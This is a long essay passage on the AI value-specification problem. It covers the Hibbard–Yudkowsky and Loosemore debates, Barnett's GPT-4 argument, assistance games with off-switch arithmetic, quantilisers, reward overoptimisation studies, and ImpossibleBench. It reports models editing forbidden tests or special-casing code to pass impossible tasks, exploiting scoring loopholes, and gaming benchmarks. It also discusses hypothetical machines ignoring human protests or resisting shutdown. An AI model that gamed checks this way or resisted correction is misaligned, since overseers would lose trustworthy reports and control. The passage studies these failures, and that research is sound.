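Hibbard complained about a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on the smiling faces in a letter to several mailing lists, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, so its failure with the tanks was no evidence against his proposal. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person, and that tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. He added that he had since revised his proposal to replace the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning.

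Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day, under the same heading, that the tank story illustrated a problem with supervised learning in general. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would have given the same result. People call that result foolish only because they compare it with what the programmers intended. He thought Hibbard was picturing a machine that reads its code and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing, and he objected that "The AI *is* the code." He added that by the time the machine could make molecular smiley faces, the smiles it was producing would far outweigh its trainers' frantic frowns.

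The two men were partly arguing about different things. Hibbard's letter is about the recogniser that supplies the machine's rewards. If that recogniser were accurate about everything the machine could build, there would be no molecular smiley faces. But engineers would measure its accuracy on human faces, and a recogniser that was more accurate than any person on a million photographs might still fail on an object designed to trigger it. Yudkowsky took Hibbard to mean that the superintelligence would know what its makers wanted, which is closer to what Hibbard argued in his *Reply to AIRisk*. That knowledge might not help, because one part of a machine could correctly classify an object as a molecular picture while the part that determines its rewards counted it as a smile.

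### Loosemore's charge of contradiction

Loosemore argues that the scenarios contradict themselves. In his view, they assume a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by logical rules and acts to maximise expected utility. They also assume what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the machine, once it has reached a conclusion, can't consider that its reasoning might have produced a silly result.

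A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. Loosemore imagines the programmers explaining this to the machine that plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip. They tell it that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example of this fallibility. The dopamine drip story makes sense, he says, only if the machine answers "I don't care." He expects a machine caught in this contradiction to redesign itself to remove it.

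This argument treats two kinds of mistake as one. The machine could be wrong about how much pleasure the drip gives, so it should listen to anyone with evidence that the drip gives less than it expects. The programmers' horror shows only that they gave the machine the wrong goal, and the machine could agree with them about that without changing its plan.

Loosemore has a better case if the machine's goal is happiness in whatever sense the programmers intended, and the machine is unsure what they intended. The programmers know more about this than the machine does, so their protest is evidence about what the goal is. Whether this applies depends on how the designers set the goal. If they tied it to a particular brain signal, what they meant by happiness doesn't affect the machine's goal.

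Loosemore also discusses adding a separate part of the program to check the machine's goals against what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. His objection holds if the check is a rule against acting without permission, because rewiring someone is an act, but Yudkowsky's warning applies if the check is one more quantity to maximise. Even with a rule, designers would have to specify which acts need permission and what the machine must disclose when it asks, since a persuasive machine could win approval for a terrible plan by describing it selectively.

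Loosemore's alternative is a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its goal isn't written as a single statement that the designers could get wrong. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples, and says that no logic-based general intelligence exists.

A made-up calculation shows the appeal. Suppose a system has 500 constraints worth one point each, and the drip satisfies 50 about pleasure but violates 300 about other things, such as consent, company and freedom. The drip then scores minus 250, whereas it would score 50 in a system with only the pleasure constraints. This protects people only if the system has acquired the 300 constraints that the drip violates, and if no single constraint can come to outweigh the rest.

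Today's neural networks resemble Loosemore's swarm more than his logical machine, because they spread what they have learned over enormous numbers of weights. The agent in the CoinRun experiment was such a network, yet it learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Spreading a goal over many elements protects it from errors in a few of them but does little against an error that the whole training set reinforces.

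### The motive to honour a wish

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued in 2013 that an AI can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfil it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the central passage. Bensinger imagines programmers writing a utility function for a "seed", a modest AI that will improve itself into a superintelligence. They write it with an imperfect understanding of human values, and that understanding still determines what the AI does long after the AI understands those values perfectly.

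Bensinger argues that programmers would still have to specify friendliness if they told the seed AI to drop its first values and become friendly once it was clever enough to know what friendliness is. They would have to write that instruction in code, and nothing in the machine already defines what they mean by "friendliness". They would need to give it a test for recognising friendliness, and the test could be wrong.

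MIRI's technical research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction don't suddenly find contraception abhorrent. Natural selection had no intentions, as the agenda acknowledges, but the example shows that understanding the process that shaped one's desires needn't change them. Similarly, understanding what another person really intends needn't lead someone to help. Con artists often understand very well what their victims want, and use that knowledge against them.

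The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a later version of the objection in a public debate on AI risk. She criticised a scenario in which a machine told to fix climate change gets rid of humans because they emit carbon. In her opening statement, quoted in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), she called it a fallacy to suppose that a machine could be "smarter than humans in all respects" and still lack the common sense to understand why people had made the request. She named this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, a term that apparently comes from Loosemore.

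Bensinger's reply covers that version, since he grants that the machine would understand the request. Mitchell had gone further in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, where she doubts that intelligence can exist apart from goals. She writes that human intelligence is deeply connected to our values, sense of self and culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that a pure intelligence could exist without a goal until somebody inserted one. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

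This is evidence about one species, whose members all grow up among other people, and even so, intelligent people have a wide range of aims. If Mitchell is right, though, the stories are wrong about how a machine would get its goal, and the factory AI with its fixed target is an unlikely design. That wouldn't reassure designers much, because they can't count on an upbringing to produce the goals they intend, any more than parents can.

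### Before or after it understands

The objection needs two premises:

1. A system able to remake the world would understand what its designers meant.
2. A system that understood what its designers meant would act on it.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that an advanced AI would know what its designers meant. The claim that it would act on that knowledge is false in general, but true of a system whose objective is to do what its designers meant, provided that the objective uses what the system has learned about their meaning. The disagreement is over whether designers can build such a system. Bensinger thinks this is very hard because they have to fix the objective before the machine understands anything.

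*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* traces this view to the assumption that a learning system might suddenly become far more capable than anyone expected. Its designers would then have to set its goals before it started learning, since they might never get another chance. But deep networks have improved fairly predictably, at least up to human level. Developers can therefore pause training while a system can't yet resist them but already understands a good deal about human values, and use that understanding to set its goal.

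A reader replying to Yudkowsky in 2024 described the change as the end of an old paradox. A machine must understand human values before it can care about them, but people expected that a machine able to understand them would already be dangerous. The understanding turned out to come before the danger. The same reader warned that this doesn't settle what training produces, because a system that reliably gives the answers people want might care about their values, be deceiving them, or have some more detached reason for giving those answers.

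The premise that now matters is that, for some period, a system will understand enough to be given the right goal and still be weak enough to correct. The length of this period depends on how quickly systems improve and on whether a goal set during it survives further training. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* leaves whether the goal would survive as an open problem.

### What language models changed

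Barnett's essay concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He agrees that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that they always thought making it care would be a further difficulty. But he argues that they also expected trouble with a third task, which he calls value identification. This means obtaining an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is and that people can inspect and use.

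A machine that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, so developers couldn't necessarily make use of its understanding. GPT-4, however, will judge an outcome that a developer describes to it, and according to Barnett the quality of its judgments is approaching that of an average person's. He expected later models to do the same for pictures and other kinds of input, which would give developers an adequate human value function to put into a machine. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 itself cares about maximising human value.

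Barnett's evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another of its researchers. Soares used the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", and explained that Mickey's objective had left out many things Mickey cared about. Barnett thinks language models will not fail like this, because they generally do what people mean instead of what they literally say. He also quotes Bensinger, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would be this good with language so early.

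Suppose the owner of the paperclip company tells a language model to make as many paperclips as it can. The model can infer that she has a budget and a limited number of customers, or reply with a question. Her order is still underspecified on its own, but the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people who run factories. It would also distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person, although nobody listed that example. To this extent, Barnett is right that one part of the problem became much easier. His argument applies to underspecified and misspecified objectives, but much less to mislearned ones.

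### Replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky answered, as in his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump story, that critics had mistaken his point. In a longer explanation the same year, he distinguished a system's beliefs from its preferences. He wrote that the story shows only that a certain amount of information has to get into the preferences. He used 13,333 bits as an example and said the problem would be much the same with anything from a hundred bits to a billion. The story does not rule out that supplying the bits might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A model that correctly predicts what people would say about a burning building has the information in its beliefs, and Yudkowsky would have expected the same of any superintelligence.

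Barnett found this beside the point because developers can build a usable value function into the process that trains another system, which makes it more than a private belief. In the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one participant described the idea as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks the same question is just as short, yet nobody thinks it would solve the problem. A third pointed out that a person on the phone is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model's knowledge could be part of the system making the decision.

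The third comment explains why the short program matters. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers all the information an objective carries about human values, whatever its source. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing might already hold most of that information, so the designers would need to add only enough to identify it.

But a short pointer can still pick out the wrong goal. A further comment in the thread observes that the result depends on which goal is simplest to point to, given everything the system knows, among all the goals that would do well in training. Suppose that, for a well-informed system, "do what people would endorse" takes 30 bits to pick out and "do what the raters will approve" takes 20. If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two for each bit, the wrong goal starts with odds of 1,024 to one in its favour. More knowledge may shorten both descriptions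 without changing the difference between them. Developers can overcome these odds with cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as the CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place.

There is also reason to expect training to improve a system's beliefs more readily than its preferences. A system with a false belief about chemistry will make mistakes in many tasks, so almost any demanding training will tend to correct the belief. A system that wants the wrong thing can still be excellent at chemistry, so only training aimed at its preferences will correct them, and only where they affect what it does. Developers do train models this way, rewarding them for being helpful and penalising them for causing harm, so the difference is one of degree.

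Some participants doubted that anyone could separate a language model's preferences from its predictions. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers build the reward model, which scores answers during training, from the language model itself, so the reward model should contain all of the language model's knowledge. Vojta Kovarik granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but he thought the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly. Such systems would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that no one could trick into breaking its rules, even without filters around it.

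Kovarik's last condition limits Barnett's conclusion the most. The extremal Goodhart argument is that a maximiser may choose a bizarre outcome that an otherwise good value function overrates. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, because Yudkowsky, in his own essay, asked only for all the judgments "you would make". But a person makes those judgments about the few outcomes she encounters. Nobody has tested how reliable her judgment would be if a powerful optimiser searched billions of descriptions for the one she would rate highest. A value function as good as a person's may be adequate for checking a system's plans but not for the system to maximise.

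Barnett also proposed observations that could settle whether the old worry still applied to more capable systems. One is a model that can pursue goals over several months, is about as good at long computer tasks as a person in the top 1 per cent, generally carries out instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down. He asked Yudkowsky whether such a model would contradict his theory. It would be strong evidence against the claim that capable systems take instructions literally, but weaker evidence about systems that no one could shut down.

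A year later, Barnett said that he hadn't changed his mind but had written too carelessly. He restated his main claim without mentioning MIRI. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected that designers would give a general AI system a specific goal and that the system would follow it rigidly to its logical extreme. He contrasted this with actual language models, which usually do what the user meant.

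People still disagree widely about what to conclude from this. The essay *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models increasingly do what people intend, even as developers apply more optimisation, and compares them to "the world's smartest 12-year-old". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarises this kind of argument as saying that training leaves a system with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the system is powerful enough or meets unfamiliar situations. Both sides can accept that current models follow most instructions sensibly, but they disagree about how far that behaviour will carry over to more powerful systems and unfamiliar situations.

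### Asking for the real intention

Bostrom's 2003 paper, which introduced the paperclip maximiser, already suggested a way to avoid listing human values. People unsure how to evaluate possible outcomes could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge those outcomes if they had thought for a very long time and had better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it to help determine "the real intention of our request", so that careless wording would do less harm. Bostrom added that the choice of the machine's top goal would still be of the utmost importance.

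Bostrom's suggestion is called indirect specification, because the designers describe how to find the objective instead of writing it out. It is compatible with the claim that human values are complex. Arbital's entry *Complexity of value* says that an AI's preferences would need to contain a lot of information if it had to do the right thing without observing people further. The entry rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution", and indirect specification is a meta solution.

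Designers would still have to say whose judgment counts and how the machine should improve it. Suppose the owner of the paperclip company would want a more profitable company after a year's reflection, and would want to give up business for music after a century's. Her intention might be either of these, or just to have enough paperclips for Monday's orders. The machine should probably just fill Monday's orders if the request is about paperclips, but it isn't clear how much reflection it should assume if the request is about the future of humanity. Different people might also reach different answers to that request, however long they thought.

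Designers would also need the machine to act on what it found. A paperclip maximiser could accurately report what its owner intended and still go on making paperclips.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a model, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer it from her behaviour. Because the machine is uncertain about the reward function and gains only when she gains, it has a reason to ask her questions and to let her stop it.

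In an invented example, a factory machine has a plan for doubling production. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to the owner valuing the plan at 10 and a 10 per cent probability to her valuing it at −50. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and she allows the plan only if she values it at 10, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the machine has a reason to let her keep control of the off switch.

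This reason weakens if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − e) − 5e, or 9 − 14e, which is less than 4 once e is above about 36 per cent. The reason also weakens as the machine learns more. If, after years of watching her, it puts the chance that the plan is bad at only one in 10,000, it does better to ignore her if she makes more than about one mistake in 2,000 decisions.

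Ignoring a person's protests would be harmless if the machine had learned her values correctly, but it learns them using its designers' theory of how behaviour reveals what people want. If that theory treats every cigarette a smoker lights as evidence that she wants to smoke, the machine may become more and more confident that she doesn't want to quit, and once confident it will ignore her protests. More evidence won't correct the mistake, because the machine interprets that evidence using the same theory.

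An Arbital page that Barnett quotes says designers would ideally have a function that arrives at people's true values once it has taken in all the available evidence. The page suggests that such a function is plausibly much simpler than a direct description of those values. It adds that, as of 2017, nobody had formally proposed one that critics didn't immediately reject.

Mitchell's Quanta Magazine column raises similar doubts about inverse reinforcement learning, which assistance games build on. People act against their own values, their values change over a lifetime, and it isn't clear whose values a machine should learn. She thinks ideas such as kindness and truthfulness depend far more on context than anything these methods have mastered. For example, we want machines to tell the truth, but sometimes also to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. As of 2026, language models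 handle many such cases in conversation, which weakens her claim that machines can't grasp these concepts but doesn't answer her question about whose values they should learn.

### Putting the intention into words

Another approach is to point at a concept that a system has already learned. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* describes a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes for a system with a separate part that assigns value to its thoughts. Developers would pause its training, get it to think about human flourishing, and adjust the valuing part to favour whatever was active in the network at that moment. They wouldn't have to define flourishing, but they would have to be sure that they had captured that concept rather than "what people call flourishing" or "what my developers are asking me to think about", and that the concept wouldn't shift as the system went on learning.

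Developers of language models mostly describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, businesses using its models and individual users want different things. It tells a model to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and explains that words such as "good" and "ethical" generally have their ordinary meanings. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI.

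A document like this would have been useless to the programmers in Bensinger's story because their seed AI couldn't have read it. It works as a specification only because a model already knows what people usually mean by the words in it. It can therefore cover an enormous number of cases that nobody considered while writing it, and it can include reasons, which help the model decide what to do when the rules don't fit.

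Ordinary meanings leave some questions open, however. A hedonist and her critics both use the word "good", but they disagree about whether a world of blissful people in jars would be good. Ordinary usage includes this disagreement, so following it won't give a model a definitive answer. Similarly, ranking the instructions of companies and users determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict, but a model still has to judge whether a particular case is a conflict and whether a user's request is harmful enough to refuse.

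A constitution also has to shape what the model does. Developers can train a model on the text, and they can have another model score its answers by how well they fit the text. In the second case, the score is a proxy for the constitution, just as the constitution is a proxy for what its writers intended. The model might learn to follow the constitution or only to write answers that the scoring model accepts, and in either case it could explain the constitution perfectly.

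## Whether AI systems behave like the maximisers in these stories

The machines in the stories consider every outcome they could bring about and choose the one that scores highest. A language model with a slightly wrong objective would be much less dangerous if it never searched like that. People who expect powerful AI systems to be maximisers have mostly argued from the theory of rational choice, which supports their view less than it first appears to. Researchers can now also observe how real systems behave when optimised against an imperfect score or given a task they can't complete honestly.

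### What having a utility function implies

The theoretical argument begins with the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one, even though together they leave it worse off. A capable agent won't let itself be exploited this way, so its preferences will be consistent. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it will then choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. People often conclude that it will always want more of something and will keep taking resources to get it.

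That conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function measures. Utility can depend on an agent's actions, or on the whole history of what it has done and seen. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser if the history in which it twitches at every step has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. A similar function can be written for any behaviour, so an observer who knows only that an agent maximises some utility function can't predict anything about what it will do.

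Useful agents can have utility functions like this too. A trading program could give a utility of 1 to the trade a ruthless profit-seeker would make if that trade is legal, and to making no trade if it isn't. Its preferences would be consistent and it would never break the law. A chess program can beat every human player while ranking only legal moves, so seizing more computers is never among its options.

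A utility function can also have an upper limit. Suppose an agent with n paperclips has a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises with n but never reaches 1. With nine million paperclips, it has a utility of 0.9. It would refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of doubling its stock and a 10% chance of destroying it, because the gamble's expected utility is only about 0.85. An agent whose utility was the number of paperclips would accept. A limit makes an agent more careful, but it doesn't make the agent stop, as in Bostrom's example of endless recounting.

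In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about real systems from consistency arguments. An agent with a rule against lying might refuse to lie now even if it expected the refusal to lead it to tell five lies later. Its preferences at each moment can be consistent even though it isn't minimising its total number of lies. The consistency theorems don't refer to time, so they don't require an agent to keep the same utility function from one moment to the next. Such an agent might lose something to a clever trader, but Carlsmith thinks the size of the loss matters. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from becoming immune to money pumps.

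A paperclip maximiser is no less consistent than the law-abiding trading program. The theorem is compatible with both, so it can't be used to determine which kind of agent developers are likely to produce.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Designers could also build an agent that doesn't maximise at all. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser*. It needs an objective, a fraction q and a trusted probability distribution over plans, such as the probability that competent managers would propose each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by the objective, keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random.

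Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. So for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to write down:

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Suppose that one in ten million of the managers' plans would be catastrophic, and that a flawed objective ranks all the catastrophic plans at the top. A maximiser would certainly choose one. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would pick at random from the top-ranked 1 per cent of the managers' plans, so its chance of choosing a catastrophic one would be one in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to a modest wish to the Outcome Pump.

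The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution, and the risk adds up over repeated use. A thousand independent choices would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 1 per cent. Designers also have to apply the rule to whole plans rather than to each step. Suppose a disastrous plan has ten steps, and a manager would take each step only one time in a hundred, so that the whole plan has a probability of one in 10²⁰. A quantiliser that chose each step separately, with q = 0.01, could make every step a hundred times as likely, and the plan would then be certain to happen.

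A developer who wants results that no manager would achieve has a reason to reduce q. As q approaches zero, the quantiliser becomes a maximiser over every plan the trusted distribution allows, and the guarantee no longer offers any protection.

### Following instructions and getting results

Carlsmith grants value fragility for the sake of argument, but he denies that designers need to build systems whose long-term values people would want optimised to an extreme. He wants systems that follow instructions safely, which means rejecting options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. A system can reject these options because of the kind of action they involve, even if it doesn't care about the same long-term outcomes as people.

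He thinks this aim tolerates much more error. An image classifier recognises cats in a somewhat alien way, and specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool any person can fool it. It may still be reliable enough for ordinary use, even on pictures unlike those in its training. Carlsmith imagines a system motivated by "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The difference does serious harm only if the system faces a dangerous choice and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic. By contrast, a system that searched the universe for the most schmonest outcome would be looking where the difference was likely to matter.

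One argument that AI systems could behave like maximisers is that people want them for the results they produce. A customer may ask a system to make as much money as possible over ten years. A rule against breaking the law will then reduce profits whenever a crime would pay, so a system trying to raise profits will also be trying to find ways round the rule. Training may make this worse, because a developer can measure a trading system's profit every day, while a court may take years to decide that one of its trades was illegal. A company that accepts less profit to keep its system within the law may also lose business to one that doesn't.

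Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously than the arguments from consistency. He discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a system that won't lie finds a way to gain power that doesn't count as lying. Giving the rule against lying more weight doesn't fully solve this. If the weight is too small, the system will lie when enough is at stake, and if it is infinite, the system may care only about reducing the tiny chance that something it does counts as a lie.

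Carlsmith points out that customers want results over years, not over the whole future of the universe. A system told to pursue profit need not want profit for its own sake, and another copy may have quite different instructions. Developers can also restrict what a system is able to do, so safety doesn't have to depend entirely on its motives. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives turning down chances to gain power.

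Both sides agree that pressure for results exists, but they disagree about how well rules hold up under it. Researchers have begun to measure this in weaker systems.

### Optimising a learned score

The earliest careful measurements for language models concern reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold standard. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

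They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce answers with higher rewards. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

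To measure how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the optimised model gives the same answers as the original with the same probabilities and grows as the two differ more. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling is approximately

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, this means that going four times as far as the best point, measured by KL divergence, would undo all the improvement. They fitted the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d, so the score falls more gradually after its peak.

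Best-of-n sampling resembles a quantiliser, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Very rare disasters therefore stay fairly rare when n is small. But the gold score could still fall as n increased, so limiting the risk of disaster doesn't guarantee that stricter selection will improve the typical result.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold standard. The proxy overstates the answer's quality, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Since Gao and colleagues observed a decline, their proxies must have made worse errors about the extreme answers that optimisation selected.

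These experiments show the effects of a misspecified score. The proxy ranked some answers wrongly, and optimisation exploited these errors. The researchers stopped after a certain amount of optimisation, so nothing grew without limit. They also did not measure true quality directly, because the gold standard was itself a reward model and could have had its own faults.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids for an agent to cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy, so no reward models were learned. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

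Their explanation extends Skalse and colleagues' geometry, in which each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The available policies form a solid with flat faces. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. But once the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along it, which may lower the true reward.

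If designers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when to stop optimising before the true reward can fall. Stopping at that point prevented a decline in every experiment, but it also ended many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The score was misspecified here too, and even an agent that maximised it completely could do only what its small environment allowed.

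### How much optimisation the data can support

Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some mild optimisation helps but doesn't say how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September, offer an approximate answer for reward models. They treat the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons between answers, and an answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement in quality is at most

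σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence. The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with their number. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy.

More data therefore helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 38 per cent.

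Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, even though it assumes that qualities are independent, which leaves out much of what a person could infer about one answer from another. Like the 2022 study, theirs concerns a misspecified score under limited optimisation.

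### Coding tasks that cannot be done honestly

Modern models often work as agents, writing and running code until it passes a set of tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests in ways that defeat the tests' purpose. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The instructions might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the program reports that 7 isn't prime. They told the models to follow the written instructions, so any model that passed the altered tests had violated those instructions.

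In one version, based on repairs to real software projects, researchers changed a single expected answer in each task. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of these impossible tasks, but only 2.9 per cent of a similar set based on short, self-contained programming problems. Models sometimes edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and sometimes wrote code that made an exception for the tested case.

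On short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate was as high as 92 per cent with looser instructions, but fell to 1 per cent when the instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which was impossible, so some of its failures may reflect an underspecified request. But the rate still exceeded 85 per cent when Zhong and colleagues left out the demand to pass the tests.

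Giving models the option to end a task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the software repairs with contradictory tests from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12. It helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An agent whose only aim was to pass the tests would never have asked for help, because asking meant failing them.

The faulty tests were a misspecified score, because they rewarded the wrong program. The models went against clear instructions to pass them, which also suggests a mislearned aim, perhaps a habit of passing tests, which earned rewards in training. Nobody can confirm this from their behaviour alone, because training may have rewarded the same shortcuts, in which case the training score was misspecified too. The task was not open-ended, since each test can only pass or fail, and a model that passes them all can't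 gain anything by taking over more computers.

### Newer evidence of reward hacking

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the model exploits. A model may use surface features such as length or flattery, give an answer without doing the reasoning it claims to have done, appeal to a judge's biases, or alter the tests and tools around it. They expect models to progress to the more serious kinds as optimisation grows stronger. Zhong and colleagues' results only partly support this. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. Developers therefore apparently reduced the behaviour while improving their models.

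*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, studies how such behaviour can begin. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train language models in four games, each with a hidden loophole in its scoring or rules. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is direct evidence that a misspecified score can shape what a model learns, although the games were designed to contain a flaw.

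Selection can produce similar results without further training. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) reports on three advanced models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, that wrote code for graphics processors. A program repeatedly prompted them for a new version and kept it if it scored better than the last. No instruction encouraged the models to exploit the benchmark, yet some of the winning code ran fast under the exact conditions the benchmark measured and was slow, or gave wrong results without reporting an error, under others. Of 53 improvements on the benchmark, 16 did not carry over to conditions it hadn't included.

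Gallego examined the causes and sorted the failures into gaming, overfitting and benign cases, so the 30 per cent isn't a rate of deliberate cheating. The score was misspecified because it left out conditions that mattered. The loop that kept the highest-scoring program behaved the most like a maximiser of all the parts of the system, and it could do so whatever the model was trying to achieve. But it searched only the versions that the models proposed, not everything they might have done to get a higher score.

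### Runaway behaviour without maximisation

Language models have sometimes pushed a quantity up without limit, though in an odd way. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether models could keep several things in balance, as a living body does. In one task, a model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. In another, it had to do the same for two independent quantities. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

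Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the additions, with occasional pauses, until it was adding 325. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target of 100.

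The model wasn't maximising its reward, though its behaviour resembles a paperclip maximiser's. It earned one point for each unit it added and lost ten points for each unit the quantity was over its target. Its last increase earned 325 points and came with a penalty of about 110,000. It received both figures after every step.

Another task gave the models ten units per step to divide between two goals, with smaller returns as each total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended up giving all ten units to one goal, which reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. The last ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if they had gone to the neglected goal.

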